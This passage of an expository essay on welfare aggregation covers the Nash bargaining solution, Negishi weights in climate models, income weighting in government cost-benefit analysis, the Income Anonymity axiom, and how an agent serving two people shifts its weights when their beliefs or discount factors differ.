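- If the set of possible gains looks the same when the two people swap places, they should gain equally.
- Removing deals that they would not have chosen should not change their choice.

He rescaled the utilities so that the deal with the largest product was at (1, 1), and showed that no deal then had gains totaling more than 2. He drew a square around all the possible gains, symmetric between the two people and with one side along the line where gains total 2. If every point in the square were available, the first two conditions would select (1, 1). The real set is smaller but still contains (1, 1), so by the third condition (1, 1) is still the choice.

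In one of Nash's examples, Bill has a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack has a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. In the deal with the largest product of gains, Bill gives Jack everything except the box, and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat. Bill gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his. To apply the weights, we divide Bill's utilities by 12 and Jack's by 5. Giving each object to whoever then values it more produces the same deal. The ball, for example, is originally worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so maximizing the unweighted sum would leave it with Bill. After the rescaling it is worth 0.17 to Bill and 0.2 to Jack, so it goes to Jack.

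Shapley's *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (1967) turned this step into a definition. An outcome is acceptable only if there are scaling factors that make it both efficient, meaning that it maximises total payoffs, and equitable in how it shares the profit. The game theorist Robert Aumann describes how the method extends to larger groups. We choose a comparison weight for each player, pretend that players can transfer weighted utility to one another, and work out what each would then receive. The result is a solution of the original game if the group could reach it without any transfers. Shapley's paper, reprinted in 1988, treats comparisons between people as a "derivative concept" that comes out of the solution.

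Yaari (1981) used these bargaining ideas to re-examine theories of distributive justice in *Rawls, Edgeworth, Shapley, Nash*. Garrabrant gives the result for any number of people and describes the post as "mostly propaganda" for the Nash solution.

### Moving the baseline

With the theorem, we don't need to compare A's utility with B's. When there are two people, the Nash solution also guarantees each of them at least half of the most they could gain. But the solution depends heavily on where each person starts.

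So far, A and B have both started from nothing. Suppose instead that A would keep 36% of the resource if they failed to agree, while the rest went to waste. A's baseline rises from 0 to 10√0.36, which is 6, and the product becomes

(10√s − 6) × 4√(1 − s)

Setting its derivative to zero gives 20s − 6√s − 10 = 0, so √s is 0.873 and A's share is 76%. The last row of the table gives B the 36% instead.

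| If they fail to agree | A's share | A's utility | B's utility | A's gain | B's gain | B's weight as a multiple of A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both get nothing | 50% | 7.07 | 2.83 | 7.07 | 2.83 | 2.5 |
| A keeps 36% | 76% | 8.73 | 1.95 | 2.73 | 1.95 | 1.40 |
| B keeps 36% | 24% | 4.88 | 3.49 | 4.88 | 1.09 | 4.47 |

In every row, dividing each person's gain by itself makes the sum and the equal-outcome rule agree. But equal gains leave A's head start in place, and the theorem applies whether A earned the 36% or stole it. Some climate models similarly use weights that make the existing distribution of income count as best.

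Rawls complained that bargaining theories lack a status quo that is "acceptable from a moral point of view". Yaari and Bar-Hillel quote this and treat bargaining from nothing and bargaining from an equal split as different rules. In the first version of their fruit problem, bargaining from nothing gives Jones all 12 grapefruit. If Jones and Smith instead start with half of each kind of fruit, each has a baseline of 600 mg. Maximizing the product of their gains over that baseline gives Jones nine grapefruit (900 mg) and Smith three grapefruit and all the avocados (750 mg).

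Garrabrant suggests setting the zeros at a default world where everyone could do at least that well, and perhaps finding that world by working out where one person's boundaries end and another's begin. This may help with theft, but it is less useful for A and B, who have no prior claim to the resource and still need someone to decide what happens if they disagree.

### Which ideal the solution favours

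On the original scales, the Nash split of 50% lies between the 86% that maximises the sum and the 14% that equalises outcomes. Rachmilevitch (2014), in *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian*, proves that for two people the Nash solution always lies between the sum-maximising and equalising solutions, and argues that it leans towards the sum-maximising one.

Whenever the Nash solution gives equal outcomes, it also maximises the sum, but the reverse doesn't always hold. Suppose two people can have (0.75, 0.75), (1, 0.7), an outcome that gives one of them 1 and the other 0, or any mixture of these. The Nash solution is (1, 0.7), which has the largest sum and the largest product but is unequal. Such cases require a kink in the frontier of possible outcomes. If the frontier is smooth, a Nash solution that maximises the sum also gives equal outcomes.

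Rachmilevitch also considers a compromise that maximises the average of two quantities, the sum of both people's utilities and the utility of the worse-off person. When each person's best possible utility is 1 and the frontier is smooth, the Nash solution lies between this compromise and the option with the largest sum.

Horace Brock had taken the opposite view in 1979. At the Nash solution, the ratio of marginal utility to utility is the same for both people, so a little more of the resource would raise each person's utility by the same percentage. Brock thought this made the solution egalitarian. In 2023 Rachmilevitch tried to combine the two views by using this shared ratio to determine which division the Nash solution is closer to. It is closer to the utilitarian division if the ratio is below 1, and to the egalitarian one if the ratio is above 1. The midpoint between them is the division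 at which utility minus marginal utility is the same for both people.

For A and B the ratio is exactly 1, because at the equal split A's utility and marginal utility are both 7.07 and B's are both 2.83. The Nash split is therefore at the midpoint. But this result depends on treating the whole resource as one unit. If we call the same resource 100 units, marginal utility per unit is a hundredth as large, the ratio falls to 0.01, and the split counts as closer to utilitarianism. Nothing about A and B has changed, so the test doesn't seem to show which ideal the solution is closer to.

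With three people the question may not make sense, because the Nash solution can give someone more than either ideal would. Rachmilevitch gives a family of cases in which utility is almost proportional to a person's share of a resource. If the whole resource is worth 10 to the first person, 6 to the second and 1 to the third, the second person's utility is about 0 when the sum is maximized, 0.79 under equal outcomes and 2 under the Nash solution.

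### Objections from the forums

Anthony DiGiovanni objected to how Garrabrant used the word "utilitarian". The post is about satisfying people's goals, but utilitarians usually care about welfare. If someone kicks a puppy and I never find out, this may thwart my goals without making my life worse. DiGiovanni also doubted that most utilitarians would feel obliged to make paperclips if 99.99% of agents wanted them. Oesterheld replied that social choice theorists nearly always mean preferences, because choices between gambles give preference utilities a fairly solid foundation that numerical measures of pleasure lack. Garrabrant agreed that the post should have had a disclaimer. The objection still limits the result, much as Sen's similar objection limits Harsanyi's theorem.

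Another reader pointed out that maximising the worst-off person's utility is Rawls's idea, and that it is controversial whether doing so is egalitarian. This counts against the weak version of the theorem. The strong version is less exposed to this objection because it requires everyone's rescaled gain to be the same.

Charlie Steiner thought the problem starts earlier, because people don't come with utility functions and someone has to model them. On this view, choosing without knowing who you are seems neutral only because your own way of modelling people feels natural to you. The proof takes the utilities as given, so it doesn't address this objection.

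A second post, *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, shows what we lose by ignoring the size of people's gains. Alice and Bob are dividing 100 tokens. Alice can sell each token for a cent, and Bob can sell each for $10 million. If their utilities are proportional to money, the Nash solution gives each of them 50 tokens, so Alice makes 50 cents and Bob makes $500 million. The post argues that the mistake was to leave out an obvious option, in which Bob takes all the tokens and pays Alice. Once they can pay each other, the Nash solution is to make as much money as possible and split it equally, which gives each of them $500 million. Nash had noted the same thing about bargainers who can use money.

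One reader replied that this gives no weight to Bob's ability to sell tokens at a far better price. The post's author answered that both people have to agree before there is any money to share, and that Bob's ability was pure luck. If Bob had paid to acquire it, he should get his costs back before they split the rest. Another reader thought that a purely rational Alice shouldn't expect more than $1, the most she could make without Bob. All three accept the mathematics but disagree about the baseline and what Bob deserves.

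### Whether the agreement is real

Each half of the theorem is easy to satisfy without the other. As *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) observes, every point on the Pareto frontier maximises some weighted sum. And any option that benefits everyone becomes an equal one if we divide each person's gain by what that option gives them. For the split that gives A 86%, we would divide by 9.28 and 1.49. Both people would then have a gain of 1, but maximising the sum on those scales would give A only 14%. Starting from nothing, only the equal split passes both tests with the same units, so the theorem rules out almost every option.

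Mariotti's *Fair Bargains* derives the Nash solution differently, starting from a principle named after Patrick Suppes and Sen. The principle forbids choosing one pair of utilities when another available pair would be better for both people, possibly after swapping their positions. For example, if (2, 4) is available, we shouldn't choose (3, 1), because swapping (2, 4) gives (4, 2), which is better for both. Maximizing the sum satisfies this principle, and so does the equal-outcome rule on a smooth frontier. If we also require that changing the units of someone's utility never affect the choice, only the Nash solution is left. This gives the solution some support as a principle of fairness, but the requirement about units again excludes any evidence that one person gains more than another.

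The theorem is much weaker as a reconciliation of the two ideals. If A really gets more welfare than B from the same share, the Nash solution ignores the difference, as the normalisation methods did, and produces a split that neither a utilitarian nor an egalitarian wants. Dividing by 7.07 and 2.83 makes both numbers 1 but doesn't make B better off. In Sen's example, the Nash solution likewise gives Ida half of the income and leaves her with half of Jon's utility, because it can't distinguish a disability that halves her welfare from a change of units.

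The weights can also change while everyone's capacity for welfare stays the same. B's weight was 2.5 times A's when both started from nothing, and 1.40 times A's once A had property to fall back on. If the weights measured how much a unit of each person's utility matters morally, it would be strange for A's property to lower B's weight relative to A's. So equal weighting and equal outcomes agree because we chose the scales to make them agree. If we can't compare people's utilities but have a baseline everyone accepts, the Nash solution is a reasonable default. Garrabrant goes further and says we might want it for fairness even if we could compare utilities, but the theorem is no reason to ignore a comparison we trust.

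Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, instead treats the weights as a society's conventions about how much each person is worth. Binmore expects social evolution to adjust these conventions until the division that people call fair is the one they would have reached by bargaining. If A and B start from nothing, A's worth would settle at 2.5 times B's. Both rules divide each person's welfare by their worth, so A's higher worth favours A in the equal-outcome rule and B in the sum. If Binmore is right, we can infer the weights from the bargain, but we can't use them to judge whether the bargain was fair.

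## Welfare weights in climate models and government cost-benefit analysis

Binmore would infer the weights on people's welfare from a bargain. Climate economists often infer them from the world's existing distribution of income, so that their models don't redistribute income. Government economists count a dollar the same whoever receives it. Critics of both approaches want a unit of welfare to count the same whoever receives it, which means giving a poor person's dollar more weight than a rich person's.

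In this section, utility means the welfare a person gets from consumption. Until the final part, we assume that everyone has the same utility function, with diminishing returns, so people differ only in how much they consume.

### How Negishi weights work

Integrated assessment models link the world economy to the climate, and economists use them to estimate how high a price on carbon emissions should be. One of the best known is RICE, which William Nordhaus and Zili Yang introduced in 1996. It divides the world into regions and adds up their welfare. For a single period, Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, writes this kind of objective as

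W = Σ Lᵢαᵢu(xᵢ)

where Lᵢ is the population of region i, xᵢ is consumption per person and αᵢ is each person's welfare weight.

An extra dollar shared among the people of region i adds αᵢu′(xᵢ) to W, where u′ is marginal utility. If utility is the logarithm of consumption, marginal utility is 1/x. With equal weights of 1, a dollar then adds 1/2,000 to W in a region where people consume $2,000 a year and 1/40,000 where they consume $40,000. Because the dollar adds 20 times as much in the poorer region, a model that can move money between regions will do so until everyone consumes the same amount.

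Negishi weights remove the incentive to move money. They set

αᵢ = 1/u′(xᵢ)

so that an extra dollar adds exactly 1 to the score in every region. With logarithmic utility the weight is simply x, and someone consuming $40,000 gets 20 times the weight of someone consuming $2,000. RICE assumes that marginal utility falls faster than this, in proportion to x^−1.5, which would make the ratio 89. In Lang's simulations with RICE, an American's weight in 2025 is roughly 70 times an African's.

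The weights depend on how much people consume in the model's solution, which in turn depends on the weights. Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, describes how modellers deal with this circularity. They first run the model without weights and without trade or transfers between regions. They then fix each region's weight in each period at the inverse of its marginal utility from that run, and run the model again. Some repeat the process until the weights stop changing.

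Takashi Negishi proved that maximising a weighted sum of utilities can find the outcome of a competitive market, provided each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility at that outcome. Climate modellers had two further reasons to use his method. They thought large transfers between countries were politically unrealistic, and they wanted a single carbon price everywhere, which cuts emissions at the lowest cost in dollars. Stanton quotes one team who feared that without the weights climate change "would be drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment".

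### What the critics say

Stanton objects that the weights make human welfare count for more in richer regions. They also make the models inconsistent, because the models still apply diminishing returns across time but not across regions. In RICE, if consumption doubles everywhere over some period, a dollar at the end counts for only about 35% as much as a dollar at the start because people are richer by then, even before any discount for the delay. But a dollar counts the same for the average American in the model as for the average African, even though the American consumes about 17 times as much.

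Nordhaus has replied that the weights only help to simulate markets. If the distribution of wealth is unacceptable, he wrote, the maximisation is "purely algorithmic" and has no compelling ethical properties. This is a reasonable defence of a forecast, but a weaker one of a carbon price presented to policymakers as "optimal". Stanton thinks most policymakers have probably never heard of the weights. The simulation also isn't quite accurate, because RICE changes the weights from period to period, whereas Negishi gave each person one fixed weight. Lang cites work by Francis Dennig, Johannes Emmerling, David Anthoff and others showing that the changing weights distort how much people save, so the result is not even Pareto efficient.

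Lang proposes separating what we value from what is feasible. If governments won't make large transfers, a modeller can forbid transfers in the model and still give everyone's welfare the same weight. Negishi weights instead turn the political obstacle into a judgement about whose welfare matters. With equal weights and no transfers, the model can't send money to poor regions, but their poverty can still affect how it divides the cost of cutting emissions.

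### Carbon prices under equal weights

Lang ran RICE once with Negishi weights and then twice with equal weights. The first equal-weight run required one carbon price for the whole world, and the second allowed each region its own. The table gives the results for two values of the utility discount rate, which is how fast the model discounts future welfare merely because it is in the future. Nordhaus uses 1.5% a year, and the economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1%.

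| Weights and prices | Price per tonne of CO₂ in 2025, at 1.5% | Peak warming, at 1.5% | Price per tonne in 2025, at 0.1% | Peak warming, at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negishi weights | $25 | 3.00°C | $100 | 1.84°C |
| Equal weights, one price | $29 | 2.93°C | $121 | 1.73°C |
| Equal weights, regional prices | $5 in Africa, $338 in the US | 2.60°C | $23 in Africa, over $410 in the US | 1.59°C |

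If every region must have the same carbon price, equal weights raise it by only about 15% at the higher discount rate, while switching to Stern's discount rate quadruples it. The weights matter much more when prices can differ between regions. At the higher discount rate, the price is then $199 in the EU, $32 in China and $10 in India, and total industrial emissions are 21% lower than with Negishi weights. The American price is 68 times the African one, close to the ratio of the Negishi weights. Prices differ this much because the model sets each region's price so that cutting the last tonne reduces welfare by the same amount everywhere.

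Equal weights don't necessarily raise a single global carbon price. Lang proves that, in a model with two regions, they raise it exactly when the poorer region would choose a higher price than the richer one. A poor region that suffered little from warming but would pay a lot to cut emissions would prefer a low price, so giving its people more weight would lower the global price. In the RICE model, Africa would choose $64 a tonne, the EU $63, the US $30, China $13 and Russia $7. Under some simplifying assumptions, Negishi weights average these preferred prices by "one dollar, one vote", and equal weights come close to "one person, one vote".

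Africa accounts for almost all of the increase in the single price. When Lang left Africa out of the equal-weight sum, peak warming went back to 3.00°C. So the 15% depends heavily on how much damage RICE predicts for Africa, and a different model could produce a different figure. RICE also treats everyone within a region as equally rich, which hides poor people in rich regions and rich people in poor ones.

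Without transfers, equal weights leave most of the inequality in place. Regional prices make poor regions better off and rich regions worse off over the whole period, though every region consumes more after 2150 because there is less warming. These changes are small compared with the gap between the US and Africa.

It is also unclear what it would mean to leave the existing distribution alone. Suppose a rich region's emissions flood a poor one. If the rich region has a right to pollute, the poor region has to pay the rich one to stop. If the poor region has a right to be free of pollution, the rich region has to pay for the damage. Lang, Kotchen and Gordon (2026) show in *Coase Meets Negishi* that these different property rights justify different welfare weights. Separating climate change from the wider inequality of wealth doesn't pick out a unique efficient outcome, because climate change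 and climate policy both redistribute welfare. The baseline problem arises again here because the regions disagree about which rights each starts with.

Stanton's simplest remedy is to publish results with and without the weights. Another is to maximise total income and drop diminishing returns for both regions and future generations. That would be consistent, but it would commit climate economists to counting a dollar the same whoever receives it, as government economists do when they add up dollars.

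### Adding up dollars

A policy passes a cost-benefit test if the total that people would pay for it exceeds the total that others would pay to avoid it. For small changes, this amounts to maximising a sum of utilities with Negishi weights, since a dollar adds the same amount to that sum whoever gets it.

Cost-benefit analysis that values benefits by what people would pay favours what wealthier people want, because they can pay more. Manski (2025), in *What is the General Welfare?*, discusses a review of criminal-justice policy by Patricio Domínguez-Rivera and Steven Raphael, who give the example of a analysis that would recommend moving police officers from a poor neighbourhood to a wealthy one. They found this troubling but still defended the method, arguing that a policy with positive net benefits produces enough for the winners to compensate the losers.

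This compensation test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, doesn't require the winners to actually compensate the losers. Manski calls the redistribution "fictional". Sen, whom Stanton quotes, objects that the test is either redundant or unconvincing. If the winners do pay, we can judge the actual result without the test. If they don't, it is hard to see why the residents of the poor neighbourhood should be content that the winners could have paid them.

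US agencies depart from willingness to pay when they value preventing deaths. They generally use one value whatever the victim's income, although richer people would pay more to reduce their own risk. Few people would want the value to depend on income, which suggests that counting dollars equally is hard to accept when the stakes are high.

### The American experiment with income weights

In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal regulation, revised Circular A-4, its guide to cost-benefit analysis. The new version let agencies multiply each person's costs and benefits by

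(reference income / person's income)^1.4

The exponent, 1.4, is the elasticity of marginal utility, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Compared with a dollar to someone on the reference income, a dollar to someone on half that income counts 2^1.4, or about 2.6, times as much, and a dollar to someone on twice that income counts 0.38 times as much.

Suppose a regulation is worth $100 to someone on twice the reference income and costs $60 to someone on half the reference income. The unweighted net benefit is $40, so the regulation passes. With the weights, the benefit is 38 and the cost is 158, so it fails. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues that a weighted dollar represents the same amount of welfare whoever gets it, which puts everyone's welfare "on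 a level playing field". On this argument, weighting everyone's welfare equally requires giving their dollars different weights.

The White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), an executive order of 31 January, required the OMB's director to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 version. Under that version, agencies should describe separately who gains and who loses, but the main calculation adds up unweighted dollars.

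British guidance has been more favorable to weights than American guidance. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the UK Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, gives an elasticity of 1.3, so a pound to someone on half the reference income counts about 2.5 times as much as a pound to someone on the reference income. The British formula is therefore nearly the same as the American one.

### Whether to leave redistribution to taxes

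Many economists would rather choose regulations by their unweighted totals and help poor people through taxes and benefits. Under the American weights, for example, a regulation could pass if it cost someone with twice the reference income $100 and gave someone with half the reference income only $15, since 100 × 0.38 is slightly less than 15 × 2.64. A tax that took the same $100 and lost half of it to administration and weaker incentives to work would still deliver $50 to the poorer person. When a government can make such a transfer, redistributing through regulation is wasteful.

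But the argument for taxes depends on the transfer happening. An agency that writes an air pollution rule doesn't set taxes, and the legislature doesn't have to compensate the people who lose from the rule. Lang's climate simulations are an extreme case, because there is no world government to tax Americans and pay Africans. The argument therefore seems strong for small domestic regulations in a country that already redistributes a good deal, and weak wherever redistribution is unlikely.

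Viscusi, in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function*, objects that the 2023 revision replaced a concern for efficiency with a concern for redistribution. As the title suggests, it is doubtful that a budget office can choose a social welfare function for society. But counting every dollar equally is also a choice of weights, so an agency can't avoid the problem by leaving the formula out. The best defence of unweighted totals is probably that everyone knows what they mean, while a weighted total depends on an elasticity that economists estimate differently.

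Weighting is also hard in practice, because for many regulations analysts don't know the incomes of the people who gain and lose. Fraas, Graham and colleagues (2025) examine such problems of data and modelling in *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*. The OMB had asked outside experts to review its draft, and one of them reports in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* that most thought the changes to distributional analysis were ill-advised. But another reviewer, Cordes (2026), writes in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that a revision was justified, with some caveats.

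Leaving redistribution to taxes also creates a problem when the regulation is about taxes. Under the 2003 rules, a payment from one person to another counts as neither a cost nor a benefit, because the dollars cancel out. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, quotes Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center, who argue that the required analysis is little help with many tax and benefit rules because it leaves out their goals. If a rule makes a benefit easier to claim, for example, the analysis includes the administrative costs but not the money that reaches poor families. Leiserson and Bryant want such rules exempted. The advice to address inequality through taxes rather than regulation doesn't work if the government also judges tax rules by unweighted dollars.

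### Income Anonymity

Income weights depend on an estimate of how much welfare people get from money. Maya Eden and Luis Mota Freitas avoid this estimate in *Income Anonymity*. Their income anonymity axiom requires that, when everyone faces the same prices, swapping people's incomes does not change the ranking of outcomes. It resembles the anonymity condition from the first section but applies to incomes rather than utilities.

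Proponents of the axiom offer two justifications for it. The practical one is that we can't measure how well different people turn consumption into welfare, so we have no good reason to assume that one person does it better than another. The moral one is Dworkin's view that incomes matter, rather than the utility people get from them. On this view, market prices measure the resources devoted to a person's life by what those resources are worth to other people, so the axiom applies only when everyone faces the same prices.

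Eden and Mota Freitas prove that if people's preferences for goods differ, at most one ranking satisfies both Income Anonymity and the Pareto principle. Income Anonymity alone seems to allow any amount of inequality aversion, since ranking by total income and ranking by only the poorest person's income both satisfy it.

Suppose Ann and Bob each have an income of 100. Ann spends all of hers on tea, and Bob spends all of his on coffee. The price of tea then doubles.

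1. Ann needs 200 to be as well off as before, and Bob still needs 100. By the Pareto principle, incomes of (100, 100) at the old prices are as good as (200, 100) at the new ones.
2. Both face the same new prices, so by Income Anonymity (200, 100) is as good as (100, 200).
3. At the new prices, 100 buys Ann as much tea as 50 did before, while Bob's 200 buys as much coffee as ever. By the Pareto principle, this is as good as (50, 200) at the old prices.

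So the income pairs (100, 100) and (50, 200) tie at the old prices. Both have a product of 10,000, and the same argument with other price changes shows that any two pairs with equal products tie. The ranking must therefore follow the product of incomes, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms. It can't follow total income, which would put (50, 200) ahead, or the poorest person's income alone, which would put (100, 100) ahead.

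The result holds whenever each person's spending on every good rises in proportion to income, even if no one's utility is logarithmic. Real spending doesn't quite follow this pattern, but when Eden and Mota Freitas applied their formula to American household data, the ranking was still close to the one given by the sum of log incomes.

The sum of log incomes gives surprisingly little support to unweighted cost-benefit analysis. It treats people's incomes symmetrically, but this doesn't mean treating their dollars equally. An extra dollar counts in inverse proportion to income, so a dollar to someone on half the reference income counts twice. That is less than the weight of 2.6 in the 2023 circular, but nearer to it than to the weight of 1 in unweighted analysis. If everyone also has to spend the same amount on necessities first, the logarithm applies to whatever is left. With necessities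 at 10, someone with an income of 20 has 10 left and someone with 40 has 30, so the poorer person's dollar counts three times as much.

### Needs that differ

Disability is the hardest case for Income Anonymity. If Ida gets half of Jon's utility from any income, as in Sen's example, their purchases don't reveal the difference, and maximizing the sum of log incomes gives them 50 each. The axiom is harder to defend if Ida has to spend 20 on equipment. If she has 60 and Jon has 40, both have 40 left for everything else. If their incomes are swapped, she has 20 left and he has 60, but the axiom still rates the two outcomes as equally good.

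Adding the Pareto principle makes the problem worse. Suppose Ida and Jon each have 50, the equipment is the only difference between them, and its price doubles.

1. Ida now needs 70 to be as well off as before, and Jon still needs 50.
2. By Income Anonymity, this is as good as 50 for Ida and 70 for Jon.
3. With 50 at the new price, Ida has 10 left after buying the equipment, which is what 30 would have left her at the old price.

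So at the old price, 30 for Ida and 70 for Jon is as good as 50 each, even though Ida has 10 left to live on after paying for the equipment and Jon has 70. As long as Ida can afford the equipment, only total income matters under the two axioms, with no aversion to inequality. In a society that includes all four people, no ranking can satisfy both axioms, because Ann and Bob's case requires treating distributions with equal products of incomes as equally good, while Ida and Jon's requires this for distributions with equal totals. Eden and Mota Freitas acknowledge that the axioms conflict for some sets of preferences, and that Income Anonymity is problematic when people have very different needs.

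Neither of their justifications covers Ida's case. We may not know whether Ann enjoys her tea more than Bob enjoys his coffee, but we do know that Ida needs the equipment and what it costs. An earlier version of *Income Anonymity* notes that Dworkin also made an exception, conceding that some preferences people wish they didn't have "may call for compensation as handicaps".

Subtracting the cost of the equipment from Ida's income before applying the axiom would again give 60 for her and 40 for Jon, but someone would have to decide which expenses to subtract. A household survey records both a wheelchair and a case of champagne as money spent, so the decision requires the kind of judgement about needs and tastes that the axiom was supposed to make unnecessary.

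## An agent serving two people with different beliefs or different patience

Climate economists deliberately give people in the RICE model different weights, but an agent that acts for two people can end up favouring one of them even if it started with equal weights and made no mistake. Its later decisions may mostly serve whoever predicted events better or was more willing to wait.

Utility here measures how strongly a person prefers an outcome, as in Harsanyi's theorem. We assume both people's utilities are on a common scale. Harsanyi's fixed weights depend on everyone agreeing about probabilities.

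### A cake and a weather forecast

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, imagines that Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. In Critch's example, they disagree about what colour the cake will look to the robot, but a disagreement about rain works the same way. Suppose Alice thinks the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.9 and Bob thinks it is 0.3. The robot will see the weather before it divides the cake, and neither Alice nor Bob cares about the weather itself.

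Each starts with a weight of 0.5. The robot scores a plan by adding half of Alice's expected utility to half of Bob's, using each person's own beliefs:

W = 0.5 × [0.9 u_A(rain) + 0.1 u_A(dry)] + 0.5 × [0.3 u_B(rain) + 0.7 u_B(dry)]

Here u_A(rain) is Alice's utility under the plan if it rains, and so on. Grouping the terms by weather gives

W = [0.45 u_A(rain) + 0.15 u_B(rain)] + [0.05 u_A(dry) + 0.35 u_B(dry)]

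The robot can maximise each bracket separately. If it rains, the effective weights are 0.75 for Alice's utility and 0.25 for Bob's. If it stays dry, they are 0.125 for Alice's and 0.875 for Bob's.

With the rainy-day weights, giving Alice the whole cake scores 22.5, half each scores 20, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 7.5, so Alice gets everything if it rains. By the same reasoning, Bob gets everything if it stays dry.

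This plan is in effect a bet on the weather, and both would accept it in advance. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from it and Bob expects 0.7 × 30 = 21, while always halving the cake would give them 20 each.

Fixed weights can't produce this result. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot halves the cake regardless of the weather. If her weight is higher, Bob never gets any cake, and if it is lower, she never does. At exactly one third or two thirds, the robot is indifferent between two divisions, but the person with the lower weight never gets more than half. So with any fixed weights, at least one of them expects less than they would from the bet.

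### The theorem

Critch's theorem covers a whole series of decisions. A policy specifies what the agent will do after every possible series of observations. It is Pareto optimal, in Critch's sense, if no other policy would give both people a higher expected utility, each judging by their own beliefs. The theorem states that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when there are starting weights w₁ and w₂, neither negative and adding up to 1, such that after any observations o the agent chooses the action that maximises

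w₁P₁(o)E₁[u₁] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[u₂]

Pᵢ(o) is the probability person i gave in advance to those observations, given what the agent did. Eᵢ[uᵢ] is person i's expected utility according to their own beliefs, updated on the observations. So the agent multiplies each person's starting weight by how well that person predicted the observations.

The proof starts from the fact that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the two people's expected utilities, with weights w₁ and w₂, because the agent can randomise between policies. Critch then imagines a hidden coin whose sides have chances w₁ and w₂. If it landed on the first side, the world works as person 1 believes and the agent should maximise person 1's utility. The second side means the same for person 2. An agent unsure how the coin landed would maximise the same weighted sum. After an observation o, it would update its beliefs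 about the coin by Bayes' rule, multiplying w₁ by P₁(o) and w₂ by P₂(o). Because the coin is imaginary, the agent isn't discovering whose wishes matter more when the weights shift. When the two people have the same beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are always equal and the relative weights never change, which is Harsanyi's case.

The theorem assumes that the agent remembers everything it has observed, and that the two people leave all the decisions to it once they have chosen a policy. It also assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still don't want to change their own. An example from *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) shows why the last condition matters. Two people each draw a ball from an urn of mostly black balls, look at it in private and put it back. Both draw white. Each thinks the other probably drew black, so both think the number of white balls drawn is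 probably odd. If they had told each other what they drew, they would have known that it was two.

Over many observations, the weights can shift a long way. Suppose Alice is sure that the chance of rain is 0.9 every day, Bob is sure that it is 0.3, and neither ever changes their forecast. Each rainy day triples Alice's weight relative to Bob's, and each dry day divides it by seven. If it rains on 60 of 100 days, both forecasts are off by 30 percentage points, but Alice's weight falls to about 1 in 150,000.

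Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested a simple agent of this kind on a simulated frozen lake. One person wanted it to reach goal 1 and was certain that its moves would always work. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and thought that each move had a 20% chance of going wrong. When the ice wasn't slippery, the agent set off towards goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. Each success had multiplied the second person's relative weight by 0.8, which left it at about a sixth of its starting value. When the ice was slippery, the first move went wrong, and the first person's weight fell to zero because they had thought a slip impossible. No later observation could restore their influence.

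Desai and colleagues also used simulations to estimate what the losing person expected at each step. That person, who wanted goal 2, remained hopeful until the agent turned, and then their expectations fell sharply. Someone in that position may be tempted to stop cooperating. Critch and Russell (2017) also say in *Servant of Many Masters* that such agreements could help negotiations succeed only if people are still willing to honour them after the bets are settled.

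### Different patience

People who agree about every probability can still differ in how much they care about the future. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, study an agent that acts for several people with different discount factors. If someone's discount factor is λ, a reward next year counts for λ times as much to them as the same reward this year. The agent maximises the expected value of

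W = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢʲrᵢⱼ

where rᵢⱼ is person i's reward at step j. The sum gives everyone equal weight, but at step j it multiplies person i's reward by λᵢʲ. Suppose Alice's discount factor is ⅔ and Bob's is ⅓. Their rewards count equally now, but hers count twice as much as his after one year, four times as much after two, and 1,024 times as much after ten.

In an example from the paper, Alice and Bob run a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it once, which costs each of them $1 million that year and raises their earnings to $6 million each in every later year. Alice wants to expand immediately, while Bob would rather never expand. The table gives the discounted value of each plan in millions of dollars.

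| When they expand | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| After one year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| After two years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After three years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

The total is largest if they expand after two years. At any point, if they expand immediately instead of waiting another year, Alice gains 0.67 and Bob loses 1.67. Her gain doesn't outweigh his loss when her relative weight is 1 or 2, but it does when her weight reaches 4.

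Bahmani and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally. After a finite number of steps, the agent can do whatever is best for the most patient person from then on, using the others' preferences only to break ties, starting with the next most patient person. Even a tiny advantage to the most patient person eventually outweighs a large loss to someone else, although this can take a long time if the two people are almost equally patient. In one example with discount factors of 0.526 and 0.524, it takes 762 steps.

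The agent can follow such a plan just by counting steps. If the discount factors aren't too close together, an efficient algorithm can find the best plan. Requiring the agent to ignore how much time has passed can reduce total welfare and makes finding the best plan NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

Changing the scale doesn't remove Alice's advantage. A steady $3 million a year is worth 9 to her and 4.5 to Bob, so we could double his weight to compensate. The agent would then wait three years instead of two, but Alice's relative weight would still double every year.

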